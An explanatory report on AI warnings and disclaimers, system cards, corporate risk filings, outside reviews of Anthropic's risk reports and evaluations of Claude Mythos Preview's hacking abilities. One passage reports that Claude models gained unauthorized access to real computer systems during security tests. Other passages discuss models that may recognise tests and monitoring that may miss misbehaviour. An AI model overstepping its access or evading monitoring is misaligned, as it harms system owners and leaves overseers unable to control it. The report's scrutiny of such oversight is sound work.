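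An older experiment found a much stronger effect. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants about medicines. All the advice was harmful, and the researchers took it from answers real assistants had given. When the assistant also told participants not to act without talking to a doctor, they were far more likely to say they would contact one. But it is easy to say this just after being told to do it, and the researchers didn't check what participants did later.

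In the same experiment, people were also more likely to say they would follow the assistant's harmful advice when it repeated the question back correctly. This result is only just statistically significant, but it has a plausible explanation. Repeating the question shows that the device picked it up correctly, and some people may take this as a sign that its answer is right too.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that a disclaimer's position had no significant effect. In the survey, 52 people rated paragraphs about money, health and AI with no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, they gave average ratings from 3.12 out of 5, for paragraphs with no disclaimer, to 3.40. People reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so the question doesn't measure much and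 the null result is weak. A few respondents said a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, which would defeat its purpose and is worth testing in a larger experiment.

### Did medical disclaimers disappear?

Until recently, chatbots often opened a medical answer by stating that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how common these disclaimers were in models released between 2022 and 2025. They put 500 common health questions to the models, three times each, and did the same with 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for images.

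The decline in disclaimers on answers to questions seems real, but its starting point is a single product from a single company, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2022 model. The published figure for images is more doubtful because it doesn't match the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models is about 10 percent, ten times the published figure.

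The definition was also narrow, because Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised consulting a professional, and the advice was stronger when the case was urgent. Grok 3, one of the models in both studies, gave no disclaimers under Sharma and colleagues' definition, yet 89 percent of its answers in the second study told the patient to see a professional, sometimes urgently.

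Part of the contrast comes from the questions, since an unexplained symptom is an obvious reason to send someone to a doctor. Another AI model also did most of the rating in the second study, and its ratings of Grok's answers agreed only moderately with those of human doctors.

Two other studies from 2026 cast doubt on the claim that disclaimers have simply disappeared. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three models on hip X-rays, and *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten on low back pain.

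| Study | Material | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Health questions, 2025 models | Saying it is not a medical professional | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Patients' undiagnosed symptoms | Advice to consult a professional | 97% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Hip X-rays | Saying it cannot give formal medical advice or a diagnosis | 60% to 97%, depending on the model |
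| *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* | Low back pain | Health disclaimers | 83% for text, 28% for images |

The X-ray results are the hardest to reconcile. GPT-4o gave a disclaimer with 97 percent of the hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues, using a similar definition, found that its late-2024 versions did so with only 1 or 2 percent of chest X-rays. Differences in model version and question wording probably explain much of the gap. In the back pain study, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of their answers about images.

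These counts also don't show what patients believed. For someone with chest pain, "see a doctor today" is probably more useful than "I am an AI", but it doesn't convey that the rest of the answer might be wrong.

### Why the same warning every time may do little

A warning that appears with every answer can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 25. If every answer has the same warning, the user has to pick at random and will find about five mistakes. If the chatbot instead says "I am not sure" with 25 answers, 15 of them wrong, the user can check those and find 15 mistakes.

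The advantage depends entirely on the chatbot expressing uncertainty where it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues showed that this is possible, because the models' internal probabilities were a fair guide to their errors and people responded to the wording. Medical disclaimers seem to be a poorer guide. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye cases to check whether disclaimers were more common where more of the answers were potentially harmful, and found almost no correlation for DeepSeek R1. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers for images that showed serious disease, but the seriousness of a disease differs from the chance that the chatbot has misread the image.

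The evidence for expressing doubt inside the answer is still incomplete, because none of these experiments compared well-placed doubt there with a permanent line under the chat box. The closest comparison, by Bo and colleagues, favored the fixed reminder, which helped on the logic questions. Coloring words according to the model's uncertainty did not significantly improve people's choices between good and bad advice. One reason may be that the colors marked uncertainty about single words, and a model can be uncertain about a word but not about the conclusion. A plain sentence of doubt about the conclusion is easier to use.

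A standing warning is also likely to become less effective as people see it repeatedly. Research on alarms makes this reasonable to expect, but an experiment with four questions can't test it.

### Text that designers write and behavior from training

Interface designers can show every user the same warning under the chat box, but the model generates any "I am not sure" that appears in an answer. How often it does so depends on its training and on the company's instructions.

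Product staff can change those instructions without retraining the model. Steyvers and colleagues produced all their versions by telling the model to mention that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Making the stated doubt accurate took more work, because they had to read the model's internal probabilities first and then request the explanation separately. A content designer would need an engineer's help to do that.

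Models' habit of giving long, confident answers may come from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, so Steyvers and colleagues suspect that this method makes models too convincing. Another possible explanation they give is that once a model has produced an answer, it generates further text to fit that answer. They tested neither idea. If the first is right, the bias comes from ordinary people's preferences rather than from copywriters.

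The same distinction applies to the claim by US states that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable. A friendly persona in an advertisement is probably the work of marketers, but a tendency to agree with users is more likely to come from training or instructions.

It is unclear who removed the medical disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues reached the models through the interface for software developers, so they could not count any warnings that designers had put on the screen of the consumer app. They also say they can't determine which design changes caused the decline. Models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers, which is consistent with either a deliberate decision by developers or a side effect of training. There is no evidence on whether marketing staff asked for the removal.

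### From minutes to years

Chen and colleagues measured beliefs right after a single video. Their second study, nine months later, used new participants, so it shows that the effect can be replicated but not that it lasts. There are signs that it fades quickly, since a few minutes of using Theta, a chatbot that made mistakes, weakened it. People who watched the companion video and then worked through the questions with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who only watched the video.

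Experience may therefore correct some of the impressions people get from chatbot marketing, since they can try chatbots for themselves every day. It can't correct their impressions of gunshot detectors or targeting systems, which the public never uses. With driver assistance, experience might even make things worse, if a thousand uneventful miles seem to confirm what the product's name implied.

Short experiments could also understate the effect of marketing. A participant watches a video once, while a Tesla owner may have seen the word "Autopilot" every day for years. The IIHS survey comes closest to measuring such long exposure, but it can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of everything else drivers had heard about Tesla. Records of real conversations are also limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what users say next but reveal little about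 what users privately believe or later decide.

A better test would randomly show new customers different names or introductory text for the same product. Three months later, researchers would ask them what the product can do and look at how often they had checked its answers. Outsiders could try this with volunteers, but an AI company could do it with millions of its own users at little cost.

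## System cards and corporate risk disclosures

AI companies describe risks more fully in system cards than in the short warning under a chat box. Publicly traded companies also describe AI risks in their annual reports. These documents contain far more evidence than advertisements do, but few customers open them. What the public learns from them therefore depends mostly on which parts appear in launch posts, news coverage and outside reviews.

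### From the model card to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a page or two with every trained model. This "model card" would list the model's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data behind it and its error rates for different groups of people. One example in the paper is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists results separately by age and gender, because a single average can hide the fact that a model works well for one group and badly for another.

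A chatbot is harder to describe because people use it for almost anything, and its behavior depends partly on filters and instructions that the company adds to the model. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 therefore covered the whole system and ran to about 60 pages. A typical system card now reports what the model can do, whether testers could get dangerous help from it, how often it deceived people or showed other unwanted behavior, and which safeguards the company added before release.

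Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of all its models together. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. The section on misalignment, which means models acting against the intentions of their developers or users, is a chain of numbered claims with evidence for each. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the argument in this section.

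### Who writes and approves them

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of these risk reports, provides the best evidence of authorship. It names four authors and two internal reviewers. Most are AI researchers, although one author, Holden Karnofsky, came to the company from philanthropy. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report externally. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed it drafts with and without the redactions.

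OpenAI's cards usually name only the company as author. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, an internal safety group advised the leadership on whether a risk was acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy that year, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made that decision. These decisions concern risk rather than the wording of a card, and there is little public evidence about what lawyers or communications staff change in the cards. Marketers are more likely to have written the launch post and product page, but that is only an inference.

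### GPT-5's factual errors, from card to product page

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how much can change between a card and a product page. OpenAI compared the new model's factual errors with those of older models on questions typical of ChatGPT's users, with web search on. The "thinking" version of GPT-5 made 65 percent fewer errors in individual factual claims than its predecessor, o3. It also gave 78 percent fewer responses with at least one major error, though about one response in 20 still had one.

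In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's responses were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain "a factual error". The company had rounded up the better of the two results and dropped the word "major". The rounding is trivial, but dropping "major" matters because a response can be free of major errors and still have several small ones. The post did keep the condition that web search was on. This is important because, in the card's test of short factual questions without web access, GPT-5 gave only about an eighth fewer wrong answers than o3 (40 percent against 46 percent).

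The product page opened by calling GPT-5 OpenAI's smartest, fastest and most useful model. The chat window carried the standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but included neither an error rate nor the information that web search makes mistakes rarer. None of these statements is false, except perhaps the loose use of "factual error". But the card's most useful advice for an ordinary user, to turn on web search for factual questions, had become hard to find by the time that user reached the chat window.

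### Late and missing cards in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. The argument has some merit if the purpose of a card is to report new dangers, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to pose any. It is less convincing for the software companies that built products on GPT-4.1 and needed to know how it failed. A month later, OpenAI published a web page with safety test results for several of its models, including GPT-4.1.

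Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company called the release experimental and said documentation would come when the model was generally available. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce anyone's exposure to its faults. Critics also said the card lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise made at an international AI summit in Seoul.

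Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a system card until six weeks later. An adviser said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had to trust this claim until the card appeared in August. Practice had improved by November 2025, when Google and xAI published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at launch. California law has since required the largest developers to publish them.

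### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it has published, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how it monitors misuse. Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each, and the large frontier labs scored in the middle.

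The average fell partly because the researchers had added new items and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time, so the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. The index also counts what a company discloses, not whether the information is favorable or correct. A company that carefully documented a dangerous model would score higher than one that disclosed nothing about a harmless model. IBM's score is nearly seven times xAI's, but that doesn't mean its models are nearly seven times safer.

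### AI risks in annual reports

American listed companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K, and false or incomplete statements can lead to lawsuits or prosecution. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

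The researchers read 444 sentences from 50 companies' filings to find out what the companies were worried about. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulations, and eight on competition, but only five on harm to society. Large technology companies tended to blame such harm on others who might misuse their models. Meta, for example, warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. Much of the language was vague, though the researchers did not measure how much.

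This pattern partly reflects the purpose of the form. A 10-K covers risks to the company's investors, so harm that an AI product does to other people belongs there only if it could cost the company money. Filings also create the opposite incentives to advertising. A company may be sued if it omits a risk that later materializes, but it loses little by including one, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk in general terms. Of all the companies, 26 percent mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of them may have been more worried about lawsuits over AI than about the effects of their own AI.

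Anthropic will probably soon have to write such reports too. By October 2026, it had filed an S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, delayed writing about the filing for a day to make time to read most of it, and remarked that it "repeats a lot".

### What the largest companies acknowledge

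*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined a range of public documents, not just 10-Ks, to see whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. The sample consisted of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. An AI model did the first round of screening and coding, and people checked the results. To estimate figures for the top 1,000, the researchers counted each of the smaller companies nine times.

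Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62 percent of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

| Risk | 100 largest | Estimate for 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
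| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0.0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these figures with the judgments of 272 experts and found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The experts may be wrong about the rarer dangers, some of which have never occurred, but overreliance already occurs. People trusted wrong answers from chatbots in the experiments on wording, yet only six of the 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged this risk.

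Among the largest 100 companies, the 13 that build general-purpose models acknowledged eight risks each on average, compared with about three for the whole group. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment. The sample includes only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report alone has dozens of pages on misalignment. The study is therefore a poor guide to what frontier labs disclose, though it is more informative about the banks, shops and manufacturers that buy from them.

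These disclosures are hard to use because companies don't always say which risk a measure addresses. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described a measure without identifying the risk it was for. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which measure addresses which risk. Their proposal deserves the usual caution about interests, since a bank paid for the study and some of the companies in it fund the researchers' institute, but it would place little burden on honest companies.

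### How AI companies write about safety

Counting the risks a document mentions reveals little about the impression it gives readers. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzes the language of 75 safety-related documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each site. They coded passages by theme and examined whom each text presented as responsible and what it left out.

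Researchers found that the AI companies they studied present safety as a duty shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely say who is responsible when harm occurs. The companies also describe safety as a process that never ends, and compare their tests with those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They welcome some kinds of regulation, but Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about liability.

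The comparison with aircraft could mislead people even if every word around it is accurate. Regulators can ground an airliner, and investigators who don't work for the manufacturer study each crash. A company that makes the comparison without being subject to similar oversight gains some of the trust that comes with it. However, Anthropic used the comparison to argue that AI needs similar tests, which is reasonable.

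The study can't show what readers concluded, and much of it is interpretation. For example, it treats appeals to shared responsibility as a way of spreading blame, although users and governments do have some responsibility and one of the Google texts it quotes calls companies and developers "the frontline of defense". It also excludes marketing pages, so it can't compare what a company writes about safety with what it writes to sell the same product.

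### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company's report on its own risks is more credible if outsiders have seen the evidence. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

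METR had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led its reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This kind of omission is the hardest for outsiders to guard against, because a reader of the public version could follow every step of the argument, find no mistake and still come away too reassured. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Even so, it could have warned readers that the missing material was less favorable than the rest.

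The public and private versions also differ on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

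The public sentence was true and matched what Anthropic thought most likely, but it made an estimate that could be above or below two seem safely below it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

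The press then changed the finding in the opposite direction. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) states in its summary that Anthropic "is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year", omitting both the doubt and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Within three months the public had heard "less than two" from the company and an unqualified "twice" from the news, when the accurate answer was an uncertain estimate of about two.

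### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company but did not alter any conclusion. By then Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff members got nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, along with company computers and desks, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic kept a right to make narrow redactions.

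So far, giving outside evaluators more access has not led to more published evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, though the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, which they could not tell as well from the public risk report.

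OpenAI announced its own program in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR and Goodfire will also take part. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, which is similar to METR's right to disclose redactions.

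Critics think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary program but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

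Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even full access would be enough. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, the group shares a building with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An accountant with such ties to a client could not audit it. These weaknesses are real, but METR's record is better than they suggest. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response. However, METR has no power over a company that ignores the mistakes it finds.

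### Short documents or full ones

The original model card was short enough for a busy engineer to read. Very few people will read a 186-page document, and length can also mislead. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a chatbot made people more confident in its answers without helping them spot errors. A long safety report may reassure people in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

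The case for publishing full documents is that outsiders can find what a summary would leave out. A security blogger's digest, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that a gap in one of its classifiers, software that screens for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through a list of the company's mistakes that appeared deep in the report, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A two-page summary by a marketing department would probably have omitted these details.

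A company can publish both a full document and a short version, and the better ones do. The short version needs its own check because most people will use that version. For example, anyone with the full chapter could catch the wrong forecast on Stanford HAI's highlights page. A good summary would give the source page for every claim and include the worst result as well as the best. A good GPT-5 summary would have included the 40 percent error rate without web access alongside the 78 percent improvement with it.

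### Does anyone read them?

There is little direct evidence of how many people read system cards. AI companies could report how many people open their cards and how far they get, but they don't seem to. The nearest substitute is data on company filings. Loughran and McDonald, in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), used logs from the SEC's website and found that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after its release. Professional investors often get filings from data services instead, so the true number is higher, but it is still tiny compared with the audience for a Super Bowl ad.

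Software developers seem to pay some attention to model cards. In a 2024 study of 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of these models then tended to rise. But developers choosing a model are hardly outsiders, and a download doesn't show that anybody read the section on limitations. In the same study, that section was among those model makers most often left empty.

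Most people therefore learn what a card says secondhand, from a reporter or a blogger, and only when a finding makes a good story. Less newsworthy warnings can go unheeded even when they matter. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

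## Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview and the charge that danger is marketing

Few people noticed the warnings in Anthropic's system cards, but its warning of April 7, 2026 made headlines in several countries. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The head of its main rival called this marketing. Outside tests have since confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about the model, but they can't show why the company publicized the danger so widely.

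### What Anthropic could prove in April

Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), presented the model together with a plan to use it for defense. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It said that before a wider release it needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

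The page made several claims, with evidence of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence at launch |
|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser | Three examples, all patched, and sealed records of many others |
| It was a leap beyond earlier models | Scores on a test built from known flaws, and comments from partners |
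| Others would soon have similar models | The recent pace of progress |
| The fallout could be severe for economies and national security | Past cyberattacks, and a rough estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year |

The three examples are good evidence. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The third was a set of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. The programs' maintainers fixed the flaws, which strongly suggests that the flaws were real.

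For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text is altered. This keeps the details from attackers, and once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can check that it had written them by April 7. But readers can't tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious, or from three examples the company chose whether there were thousands like them.

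Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public. A technical post credited to 26 people, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), calls the model "strikingly capable" at security tasks. In May, some of the same researchers explained the limited release more exactly in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that they had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them.

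The launch page names no author, so it is only an inference that communications staff worked on it. The researchers' own wording was about as strong as the page's, so publicists probably didn't cause the alarm by exaggerating what engineers had told them. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials, and it wrote on the page that America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Readers might not expect this political argument in a product announcement.

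### What the press changed

Reporters mostly attributed the claims to Anthropic but altered some of them. Anthropic had written that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Quartz (2026) changed the comparison to "human security researchers", a much higher standard because most people can't hack.

Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, wrote that Anthropic had suggested the model was "too dangerous for public release". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, used the phrase "too powerful for general release". Both phrases fairly summarize the mood of the announcement, but they omit Anthropic's statement on the same page that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class "at scale", once the safeguards were good enough. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable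 5, a public version with safeguards. Readers who remembered only "too dangerous" could easily have taken the release for a broken promise.

### The charge that fear sells

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the April announcement "fear-based marketing". Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, a column by Rob Walker, adds that OpenAI soon released its own security tool with restricted access. Altman may have been right about Anthropic's motives, but OpenAI's decision suggests it thought the precaution made some sense.

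The warning could help sell the product. A bank that hears of a model finding flaws that experts missed for 27 years has a strong reason to want that model, especially if its competitors already have it. The launch page listed the price that partners would pay once their free use ran out. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the June models cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship. But they also topped rankings for coding and scientific research, so customers had reasons other than fear to pay more.

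Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that knows of a danger should say so. Walker, who thinks AI companies talk far too much about doom, agrees that they should not hide the risks. A quiet general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Anthropic could have told only the software makers, as researchers usually do when they find a flaw, but a secret shared with more than 50 organizations would probably have leaked. Smaller companies outside the project also needed to know that they might soon have to install security updates faster.

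This reply justifies issuing a public warning, but not every claim in the warning. Whether the warning was exaggerated depends on what the model could do, and outsiders have been able to test that.

### What outside tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview before the launch. *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones.

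AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

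AISI's conclusion was narrower than Anthropic's. It found that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, although AISI had not tested any. Quinn reported the uncertainty correctly.

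In May, AISI published results for a newer version, which took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, part of the improvement could be luck. Shah wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". But according to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since April 7. The first evaluation had therefore understated the capabilities of the model in use, and the public did not learn this for five weeks.

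Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough test of the charge of exaggeration. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic's announcement had joined. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5, though the overlapping ranges make the size of the gap somewhat uncertain.

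The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations that Epoch followed, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This increase may not show that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, because Anthropic had just given many organizations a large budget for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found flaws better than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its lead in finding flaws was uncertain.

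Anthropic predicted that others would catch up, and they soon did. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert puzzles, slightly more than Mythos Preview. This seems inconsistent with AISI's April figure of 73 percent for Mythos Preview, unless the institute changed the puzzles or the scoring in between. Either way, the two models were close on this test. AISI attributed the new hacking skills to general progress in AI rather than to anything peculiar to one company. These findings make Anthropic's warning more credible, but they also make Mythos Preview look less special.

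In December, AISI answered part of the question it had left open in April. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had also gone through a security review. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

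News reports treated these limits differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained in its first paragraph that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gave the time of the fastest of the 12 runs.

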